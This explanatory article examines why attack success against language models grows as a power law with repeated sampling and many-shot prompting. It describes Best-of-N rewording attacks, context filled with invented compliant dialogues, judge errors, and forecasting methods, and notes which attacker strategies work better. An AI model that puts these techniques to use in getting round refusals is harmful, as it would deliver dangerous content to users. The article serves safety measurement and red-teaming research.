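# How harmful output rates grow with repeated sampling and longer context

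## What are repeated sampling, many-shot prompting and a power law?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers through a series of random draws. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and a well-trained model refuses nearly every such request on a single ordinary try. Two simple techniques make refusal less likely to hold. In repeated sampling, a person sends the same harmful request many times, usually with small random changes to its text, and succeeds if any answer complies. In many-shot prompting, the person asks only once but puts many example dialogues before the request, all showing an assistant that complies. Researchers have found that both techniques make harmful output more likely along a smooth curve as the number of attempts or examples grows. They usually describe the curve as a power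 law, which means roughly that each tenfold increase in attempts or examples shrinks the model's remaining resistance by the same factor.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A second piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The softmax converts their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A decoder that samples from these probabilities picks the fourth token about once in fifty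 draws, while one that always takes the most probable token never picks it.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens these probabilities. The softmax divides every score by the temperature T first, so that token i receives the probability

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the token's score. In the toy case the fourth token has a probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5, 1.9% at 1 and 7.9% at 2. However low the temperature, as long as it stays above zero, every token keeps some positive probability, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Some decoders therefore cut off the tail: they keep only a fixed number of the most probable tokens, or the smallest set that covers, say, 95% of the probability, and draw from those. Users cannot always choose. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, tells its customers that Claude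 Opus 4.7 ignores all of these settings.

By convention, a temperature of zero means the decoder always takes the top token. The same prompt should then always yield the same answer, but in practice it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation mainly to the load on the server. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. A server processes several users' prompts in one batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The resulting differences in the tokens' scores are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

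A single different token can change the rest of an answer a lot, because the model computes every later token from text that includes it. An answer that happens to open with an apology will usually go on to refuse, while one that opens with agreement is more likely to help.

### Refusal training, and why it leaves some variation

A model trained only to continue text from a large collection of documents does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to refuse later. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. When people prefer refusals to harmful answers, this training makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability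 of Safety*, notes that such methods may not explicitly train the model to make the same decision every time it is sampled.

Developers can also place a separate filter around the model. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of its research on long series of example dialogues, describes a filter that classifies and modifies a prompt before the model receives it. Such a filter reduces how often harmful text reaches the user without changing the model's own probabilities. Measured rates of harmful output can therefore differ widely between a bare model and a finished product.

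A model may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and comply with it on another. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and sampled 20 answers to each prompt from each model, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. One request for harmful instructions received three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. As expected, labels varied more at higher temperatures. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with more than one label rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

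These numbers overstate how often a firm refusal turns into a harmful answer. A change from refusal to partial answer also counts as a change of label, and Larsen attributes some changes to the labelling model rather than the model under test. Instability also varied widely by topic. By Larsen's criterion, none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable, but 100 of the 112 about copyrighted text were, and it is debatable whether complying with those does any harm.

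### Requests, judges and success rates

To measure harmful output rates, researchers need a fixed list of harmful tasks, such as the widely used HarmBench. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), the main experiment on repeated sampling, used 159 direct requests from HarmBench. It left out the copyright items, the least stable category in Larsen's data. Here, a request is one such task, whatever its wording, and an attempt is one response the model produces for it. The per-attempt rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt yields a harmful response.

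When there are thousands of attempts per request, another language model, called a judge, usually decides which responses are harmful by following written grading instructions. Judges recognise plain refusals well. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of grading methods, all the language-model judges scored above 0.9 on them. Answers that only look compliant are harder to grade. One judge gave an average harm score of 0.961, on a scale from 0 to 1, to replies that agreed to help but contained nothing useful, although its instructions class such replies as harmless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges do better on explicit harms such as violence than on bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

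Repeated sampling magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 attempts is 63%. A single false alarm makes the request count as a success even if the model never fulfilled it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial tests and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. It also found that false alarms inflate Best-of-N results in particular. Hughes and colleagues read every response that their judge had flagged, which removes false alarms but cannot recover harmful responses that the judge missed. They also counted a response as harmful if it gave relevant information, even when the information was incomplete, so their successes vary in seriousness.

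The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR at k is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over repetitions of the experiment. The failure share is the share of requests that the model still refuses after k attempts. If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) start from this formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and define the rate for a whole test set as the average of this probability over the requests.

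An ASR without its k is close to meaningless, since the same model can look almost safe at k = 1 and very vulnerable at k = 10,000. Leaving out k can easily lead to the mismatched comparisons that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that published ASRs often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

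### The two experiments

Hughes and colleagues call their method Best-of-N. They generated up to 10,000 versions of each request by making random surface changes that left the text readable, then sampled one response to each version from the leading models of 2024. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate was 0.6% for one attempt with the plain request and 78% after 10,000 altered versions.

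In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled the context, the text a model receives as input, with demonstrations of unwanted behaviour. Each demonstration, or shot, is an invented dialogue in which an assistant readily answers a harmful question. They used up to 256 shots and put the real request after the last one. According to Anthropic, the models still tended to refuse after a handful of shots, but beyond a certain number harmful answers became increasingly common.

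The horizontal axis is the number of draws for best-of-N and the number of shots for many-shot prompting. With more draws, a request has more chances to succeed even if p stays the same. Many-shot prompting needs only one draw, and p itself rises with the number of shots. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore describes the effect of repeated attempts, not of adding shots.

### Exponential and power-law decline

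If a request has the same probability p of succeeding on every attempt, the probability that all attempts fail declines exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. A power law has the form a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. Multiplying k by a fixed factor, such as ten, always shrinks the value by the same proportion. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how much the value falls with each tenfold increase in attempts. With b = 0.3, a tenfold increase multiplies the value by 10^(−0.3), or almost exactly one half.

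The table compares a single request with p = 0.01 to a power law with exponent 0.3 that starts from the same value at 10 attempts.

| Attempts | Failure probability, one request with p = 0.01 | Failure share, power law with b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.453 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.227 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.114 |

At 100 attempts the two columns are still close, so a test that stopped there might not distinguish them. By 1,000, at least one attempt at the single request has almost certainly succeeded, while under the power law every attempt has failed for more than a fifth of the requests. The failure rate falls to 1% after about 460 attempts under the exponential and about 33 million under the power law.

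Researchers usually look for a power law by plotting the data on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 attempts is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of y = a·k^(−b) gives log y = log a − b·log k, which is a straight line with slope −b. Exponential decay curves downwards more and more steeply on the same axes. A straight downward line therefore means that each tenfold increase in k reduced y by the same proportion over the range measured.

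Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to −log(ASR), the negative natural logarithm of the attack success rate, and not to the failure share, which is the fraction of requests that remain unbroken. The two are nearly equal when the failure share is small. For example, a failure share of 0.10 corresponds to a −log(ASR) of 0.105, while a failure share of 0.90 corresponds to 2.30. An exponent of 0.3 in their fits therefore means that −log(ASR) halves with each tenfold increase in samples, but the failure share comes close to halving only once it is small.

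### Noise floor and reachable mode

If enough attempts will eventually extract a harmful answer, there are two quite different accounts of what those attempts have found.

The first explanation is a noise floor, a minimum per-attempt rate of harmful answers that comes from randomness in sampling and is the same for every request, whatever its wording. It is like a worn padlock that opens on one tug in 100,000, whatever digits are on its dials. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* shows how small chances can add up within a single answer. If each draw has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, an answer of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one, and the model builds the rest of the answer on it. An implausible token is far from a coherent harmful answer, so the floor for harmful answers could be much lower than this figure suggests.

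On the second account, the attempts have reached a mode that the model had all along. A reachable mode is a set of inputs, rare in ordinary traffic, on which the model produces the harmful output at a substantial rate. The padlock in this case is sound and opens at the right combination. Someone who spins the dials at random will eventually find that combination, and can then use it to open the padlock every time.

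Success counts alone may not show whether a model complies rarely under every wording or often under a few. One model might comply with a certain request once in 100,000 attempts under any wording, while another might comply half the time under one in every 50,000 wordings and never under the rest. If each attempt uses a fresh random rewording, both models have a per-attempt success rate of 1 in 100,000 and a 63% chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts. If somebody resubmits a wording that worked, the first model will almost certainly refuse, while the second will comply about half the time.

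## Why does success over many attempts grow as a power law?

Hughes and colleagues released their measurements of repeated sampling in December 2024 and presented them at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages are out of date. The shape of the curves is still of interest because elementary probability gives a quite different shape for any single request.

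### The growth curves of 2024

The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 and stopped sampling for a request when a response appeared to comply. After 10,000 attempts, the attack success rate was 89% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was 94% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and 52% for a version of that model hardened with a defence called circuit breaking.

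Much of this success came early. The success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 41% after 100 attempts, more than half of its final value, and the next 9,900 attempts added 37 percentage points. For the two Gemini models, only 22% to 30% of the successes came within the first 100 attempts.

The researchers also gave models the requests as text inside an image and as recorded speech. They made up to 7,200 attempts, with random changes suited to each medium.

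| Model | Typed text, 10,000 attempts | Text in an image, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | takes no audio |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The smaller number of attempts explains little of the gap between the columns, since typed text had already reached an 87% success rate on GPT-4o by attempt 7,200.

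A single run of this experiment gives a jagged curve that depends on luck, because a request may happen to succeed on its third attempt or its three-hundredth. To smooth it, Hughes and colleagues simulated 100 runs by redrawing each request's recorded attempts in random order, and averaged the results. They then fitted the formula

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts. Ordinary linear regression on log-log axes gave them a and b. They spaced the values of N evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the thousands of points at large N would not dominate, and left out the first five points.

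The line fit the data well for many models and for all three media. The slopes were similar across models, but the heights differed a lot. The published percentages give rough estimates of the slopes. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, which gives an exponent of about 0.28. For GPT-4o, which reached 50% at 100 attempts, the same calculation gives about 0.39. Each estimate uses only two rounded points, so neither will match the fitted exponent exactly.

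If two models have the same exponent of 0.3 but one has twice the height a, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts on the model with the larger a to reach the same success rate, because 2^(1/0.3) is roughly 10. This factor is the same for any target success rate.

Some curves deviated from a power law. GPT-4o's −log(ASR) bent slightly downwards at large N, so success grew a little faster than a power law predicts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B flattened instead, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to their grading. A run stopped when the judge flagged a response as harmful. If a human grader later found the response harmless, they changed the result to a failure, but the researchers did not make the remaining attempts, so the request may have looked more resistant than it was.

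### Figures for newer models

Developers and testing companies now publish success rates at several numbers of attempts, but mostly for prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent has to process, such as an e-mail or a web page, and succeeds if the agent obeys it. Because the attack is different, the percentages are not comparable with those for HarmBench requests, but the question of how they grow with the number of attempts is the same.

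The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. For attacks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, its main figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This was 5.7% (chemical) and 6.2% (biological) for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% (chemical) for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These attempts use known jailbreaks, some spread over several turns, so they are much stronger than a plain request. For prompt injection, the tracker allows up to 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a success rate of 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

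Anthropic published a fuller breakdown in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model. One test uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute and others, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards.

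The card reports two more tests in which testers attacked each scenario repeatedly. In 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models made 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. In 129 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts each, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and 11 scenarios had at least one success. When Anthropic switched on the product's strongest safeguards, no browsing attack succeeded.

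Earlier Claude models show the same kind of growth at higher rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

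The last column of the table gives a simple prediction to compare with these results. It is the value of 1 − (1 − p)^k if every scenario has the same per-attempt rate p, equal to the reported average.

| Model and test | Average success per attempt | Attempts (k) | Measured success within k attempts | Prediction from one shared rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
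| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | practically 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28-scenario benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, 28-scenario benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 8.5% | 31% |

Measured success falls short of the prediction in every row. Part of the shortfall could come from similar attempts, since an attacker gains little from trying near-copies of a failed attack. But Anthropic's counts also point to large differences between scenarios. In the browsing test, the average success rate against Opus 5 was 3.70%, or about 48 of 1,290 attempts. All the successes came from 11 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts succeeded, while the other 118 scenarios had none.

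This kind of growth can also occur when an attacker repeats a request without changing its wording. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests in their original form, at a temperature of 0.8, the default of the software that ran the model. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests. Hughes and colleagues also resampled unaltered requests and found that success grew considerably more slowly than with rewordings.

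### The puzzle

For any one request, the probability that every attempt fails declines exponentially with the number of attempts, not as a power law. Each attempt in Hughes and colleagues' experiment starts a new conversation, so the model has no memory of earlier ones, and each uses its own random rewording of the request. The attempts are therefore independent and have the same probability p of success, so the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k.

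When k is large, −log(ASR) for a single request nearly equals (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k attempts fail, so it should also fall exponentially. Yet in Hughes and colleagues' average over 159 requests, it fell as a power law. Plotting −log(ASR) rather than the failure rate therefore doesn't explain the power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues investigated this discrepancy using data from the Hughes experiment (the two teams share several members). They plotted a separate curve for each request and found that each one fell exponentially, while the average of the same data followed the power law. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because Hughes and colleagues' smoothing procedure shuffles each request's attempts, which pushes the individual curves towards the exponential form. The shuffled data would not show whether success became more or less likely as a run went on. However,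 there is little reason to expect such a drift, since every attempt was a separate conversation.

The power law must therefore arise in the averaging over requests, which can have very different values of p.

### Averaging over easy and hard requests

Suppose, for example, that a model complies with one request on 10% of attempts and with another on 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the easy request has almost certainly succeeded at least once, but the hard one still has a 90% chance of having failed every time, so the average chance of total failure is 45%. If both requests had the average success rate of 5.05%, that chance would be 0.6%. After 1,000 attempts the average is still 18%, almost all of it from the hard request.

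When requests vary widely in difficulty, the easiest succeed within a few attempts and no longer contribute to the failure share. The next easiest succeed after some dozens of attempts, and harder ones take longer still. After k attempts, the requests that remain are mostly those with a per-attempt success rate below about 1/k. The average failure share therefore falls at a pace that depends on how many requests lie in each range of difficulty, while each request's own exponential decline determines only when it drops out.

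The simplest case is a test set whose per-attempt rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failure share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

For large k this is a power law with exponent 1. Each request's chance of failing all k attempts falls exponentially with k, but one request in a thousand has a success rate below 0.001 per attempt, and one in ten thousand has a rate below 0.0001. These hard requests keep the average chance of failure from falling exponentially.

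Each request stays equally hard throughout such a run, and the model does not grow more resistant. Among requests that have failed k times, the next attempt succeeds less often as k grows because the easier requests tend to succeed early and drop out of the group. A long series of failures is therefore evidence that a request was hard from the start.

For the same reason, the power law depends on repeating the same request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) contrasts repeated attempts at one harmful request with a stream that uses a new random request for each attempt. Each attempt in the stream succeeds with the same probability, the average of p over all requests, so the chance that all of them fail declines exponentially. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer therefore does better by switching requests, while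 one who needs a particular answer faces the slower power-law decline.

### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues worked out exactly which spreads of difficulty produce a power law. Let f(p) be the density of per-attempt rates, the curve whose area between two values gives the share of requests in that range. The failure share after k attempts is then

F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). This factor is nearly 1 for rates far below 1/k and nearly 0 for rates far above it. As k grows, only the part of the density next to zero matters. Suppose that the density there has the form

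f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1),

with positive constants C and b. Putting this into the integral and substituting u = kp gives

F(k) ≈ ∫₀^∞ C·(u/k)^(b−1)·e^(−u) du/k = C·k^(−b)·∫₀^∞ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du.

The last integral is the gamma function, Γ(b), which depends on b but not on k. The failure share is therefore approximately C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), a power law with exponent b. At large k the failure share is small, so −log(ASR) is approximately equal to it and follows the same power law.

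Their first theorem makes this precise. If f(p) equals C·p^(b−1) for all sufficiently small p, apart from an error that shrinks faster as p goes to zero, then

−log(ASR at k) ~ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as k grows. In words, if the number of requests near zero follows a power law with exponent b − 1, the success curve eventually follows one with exponent b.

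The second theorem runs in the other direction. If −log(ASR at k) ~ A·k^(−b), then under mild conditions on the regularity of the density,

f(p) ~ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) as p approaches 0.

An exact power law in k can therefore come only from this kind of distribution. Several familiar distributions meet the condition, including the uniform one above, with b = 1. Every Beta distribution, from a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, also meets it, with b equal to its first parameter. A distribution that has no probability near zero does not.

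The exponent b depends only on the hardest requests. When b is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, though the area under it stays finite, so requests are concentrated where the model hardly ever complies. The smaller b is, the more of the set lies close to zero and the less each tenfold increase in attempts achieves. If b were above 1, these very hard requests would be scarce.

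Schaeffer and colleagues compared this account with the measured success rates of individual requests and found densities of roughly the required form. They had to allow for a maximum success rate, since most models complied with even the easiest requests on only 1% or 10% of attempts. The comparison cannot cover rates close to zero, because in 10,000 attempts a request with a rate of 1 in 100,000 yields no success about nine times out of ten, and one with a rate of 1 in a billion almost never succeeds. The experiment therefore shows how many requests have rates below 1 in 10,000, but not much about how those rates are distributed.

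### A worked example

If a test set has the density f(p) = 0.3·p^(−0.7) for p between 0 and 1, then C and b are both 0.3. Since 0.3·Γ(0.3) is about 0.90, the theorem gives a failure share of about 0.90·k^(−0.3).

This density also makes the survivors easy to count, because the share of requests with a rate below x is x^0.3. Half of the requests have a rate below 0.1, a quarter have a rate below 0.01, and each further tenfold drop in the rate halves the share again. The table compares that share with the failure share. Its last column gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds on a request after k failures, which for this density is 0.3/(k + 1.3).

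| Attempts (k) | Share of requests with p below 1/k | Failure share, 0.90·k^(−0.3) | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.030% |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.0030% |

The two middle columns are close, as expected if the requests still failing after k attempts are mostly those with rates below 1/k. The approximation is already good at 10 attempts, where the exact failure share is 0.44, but it is poor at a single attempt, where the formula gives 0.90 and the exact value is 0.77.

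The last column falls about tenfold with each tenfold increase in attempts. The chance of success is 23% on the first attempt and about 1 in 33,000 after 10,000 failures. Even so, the next 90,000 attempts would break half of the requests that withstood the first 10,000.

A first-attempt success rate of 23% is much too high for a safety-trained model. Dividing every per-attempt rate by 100 makes the example more realistic, with a highest rate of 1% and an average of 0.23%. The failure share now depends on k/100 instead of k, which moves the whole curve to the right by a factor of 100. The failure share takes 10,000 attempts to fall to 0.23, compared with 100 attempts in the original set. On log-log axes, the line has the same slope but is about four times as high, because 100^0.3 is roughly 4.

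This may explain why Hughes and colleagues found similar slopes but different heights. If training makes one model twenty times less likely than another to comply with each request, the two models will have the same exponent but different values of a. All the models faced the same 159 requests, and largely the same ones may well have been hard for each model. The argument does not show that refusal training works this way. Training that mostly affected requests with which the model already seldom complied would also lower b.

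### Why Llama 3 8B did not follow the law

Because the power law depends on requests with extremely small rates, it should disappear when a test set has none. Suppose the lowest per-attempt rate in the set is 0.001. The failure share after k attempts can then never exceed 0.999^k, which is 37% at 1,000 attempts, 0.7% at 5,000 and 0.005% at 10,000. This limit holds however the other requests' rates are spread out, so the log-log curve must eventually bend downwards.

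Llama 3 8B was an exception, with −log(ASR) falling faster than any power law. Its curves for individual requests were exponential, like those of the other models. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to how success rates were distributed across requests. By their count, at least one attempt succeeded for every request within the sampling budget, so there was no concentration of requests with per-attempt success rates near zero to slow the average's fall.

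Their description is hard to reconcile with Hughes and colleagues' own figure of 94% for the same model, and with a curve that flattened at large N. Most likely, one count includes responses that the judge flagged but human graders later rejected, and the other leaves them out. The counts differ by nine or ten requests out of 159. If those requests count as successes, Llama has no hard requests and its curve drops steeply, but if they count as failures, about 6% of the requests appear never to succeed, however many attempts are made, and the curve levels off. At high success rates, a few grading decisions can therefore determine which way a curve departs from the power law.

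A noise floor would also cut off the density. If every request had a per-attempt rate of at least 1 in 100,000, whatever its wording, the failure share would fall below 1% by about 460,000 attempts. Curves that end at 10,000 attempts could not show the resulting bend, because the floor would have produced very few successes by then. A bend alone does not prove that there is a floor, since the hardest request in a small test set may not be very hard. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation for departures from the line, based on a crossover between polynomial and exponential growth.

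### The same curve in mathematics

This reasoning applies to any collection of tasks that differ in difficulty and that a model attempts repeatedly, whether or not they involve harm, refusal or safety training. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues let models retry mathematics and programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that −log of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, and that Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern in jailbreaking soon afterwards.

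Schaeffer and colleagues applied the same analysis to mathematics and jailbreaking. For mathematics, they tested Pythia, a family of openly available research models, on 128 problems from MATH, a standard test set. With repeated attempts, success on each problem approached certainty exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law. The single-attempt success rates were concentrated near zero. Since a failure in this setting is just a wrong answer, a power law in a jailbreaking test does not indicate a weakness specific to refusal training. The absence of a power law would not show that the training was sound, either. Llama 3 8B lacked one because it was the easiest of the models to break.

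The theorems do not explain why the rates pile up near zero in the required way. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that test-set designers aim for a spread of difficulty and avoid tasks that are all trivial or all impossible. The other is that researchers may be more inclined to publish a clean power law than an irregular curve, which would make the pattern look more general than it is. Under either conjecture, the curve depends on the test set as well as the model. For example, replacing half of the 159 requests with ones that a model answers readily would halve a and leave b unchanged.

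## Is the curve really a power law, and how far can it be extrapolated?

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes time and money, and an attacker may make far more attempts than a tester can afford. If success follows a known curve, a tester can measure the first part and calculate the rest. These forecasts are usually accurate to within a few percentage points at ten times the number of attempts measured. Two papers from 2026 dispute the shape of the curve beyond that range, where grading errors also start to matter a great deal.

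### Forecasts from a straight line

Hughes and colleagues fitted their line to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000. They did this separately for each of 100 simulated runs and averaged the predictions. For text, the forecasts missed the measured attack success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts to 7,200 attempts missed by an average of 6.3 points for images and 2.5 points for speech.

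The forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for models with high final rates. A tester who relied on the forecasts would therefore underestimate the risk for the most vulnerable models.

Hughes and colleagues also read the trend as a sign that repeated sampling may eventually succeed on any request, though they call for tests with many more attempts. A good fit is weak evidence for this, because a·N^(−b) goes to zero as N grows for any positive b. Extending the curve far enough therefore always predicts complete success, whatever the hardest requests are like.

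### Forecasts from the spread of difficulty

A line fit uses only the average over requests. That average depends on the distribution of per-attempt rates across the test set, so a forecaster can instead estimate the distribution and calculate the curve from it.

Requests that never succeed in the sample are hard to account for because their success rates could be anywhere close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues handle this by grouping the rates into bins as narrow as the sample can resolve. They know how many requests are in the lowest bin, though not their individual rates, and they choose a distribution that puts about the same share of requests there.

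On the real data, the distribution method and the line fit gave broadly similar exponents, with closer agreement for mathematics than for jailbreaking. To compare their accuracy, Schaeffer and colleagues generated artificial data with a known exponent and gave both methods only part of it. The distribution method's relative error was about ten times smaller, or equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling for the same accuracy. However, the artificial data followed a power law by construction, so the test leaves open whether results from real requests do.

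Feng, Liu and colleagues develop a similar approach, which they call SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the per-attempt rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large N this gives

ASR at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

Here α is the exponent b, and the ratio of gamma functions sets the height of the curve. A larger α means faster growth, although one passage of the paper states the opposite. The researchers estimate both parameters from the number of successes each request had in n attempts. In most cases their best forecasts came from a version that starts at the measured success rate and uses only α:

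ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n)·(n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and the exponent α is 0.3, the share that have not succeeded should halve from 40% to 20% by 1,000 attempts and reach 10% by 10,000.

The main test used the same 159 HarmBench requests as Hughes and colleagues, with twelve combinations of two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B), three kinds of attack and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's results table, or 1.25 according to its introduction. The largest error was about 6 points, for random rewordings against GPT-4.1 mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Using 80 requests instead of 159 raised the average error slightly, to 2.1 points.

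The paper compares its 1.66 points with 12.04 for a naive method, which is a weak baseline because it takes each request's observed success frequency as its true rate. A request with no success in 100 attempts therefore counts as unbreakable, even if it would probably succeed within 1,000. SABER also did better than a line fit in the style of Hughes and colleagues, which is the more informative comparison.

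Forecasts like these matter because the attack that does best in a test with one attempt per request may not do best over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random rewording succeeded less often on the first attempt than a language model trained to write adversarial text. Under one of the judges, random rewording had overtaken the trained model by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

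Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts also tended to be too low where success was high. Forecasts that assume a fixed exponent would tend to be too low if the exponent actually rises with the number of attempts.

### An exponential end under strong attack

In March 2026, Indranil Halder, Annesya Banerjee and Cengiz Pehlevan reported such a change in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They added an adversarial string (text that an algorithm had optimised to weaken refusal) to each harmful request and sampled many responses. The paper calls this prompt injection, although the string is added directly to the request, not hidden in material that an agent reads.

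Their formula starts from the probability that a response is safe, which is 1 − p. Across all requests, this probability has some highest value, written e^(−μ̂), with μ̂ at least zero. They assume that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of that value is about ĉ·ε^ν̂. The failure share after a large number of attempts k is then approximately

ĉ·Γ(ν̂+1)·e^(−kμ̂)·k^(−ν̂).

The last factor, k^(−ν̂), is the power law, with ν̂ in place of b. The constant ĉ measures how many requests are near the highest safe probability, and the gamma function comes from averaging over them. The factor e^(−kμ̂) is the exponential decline of the safest request.

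If μ̂ is zero, some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, the exponential factor equals 1, and the formula reduces to Schaeffer and colleagues' power law. If μ̂ is positive, even the hardest request succeeds on a fraction 1 − e^(−μ̂) of attempts. On log-log axes the curve then slopes downward at ν̂ + kμ̂, so it looks straight while k is small and steepens as k grows.

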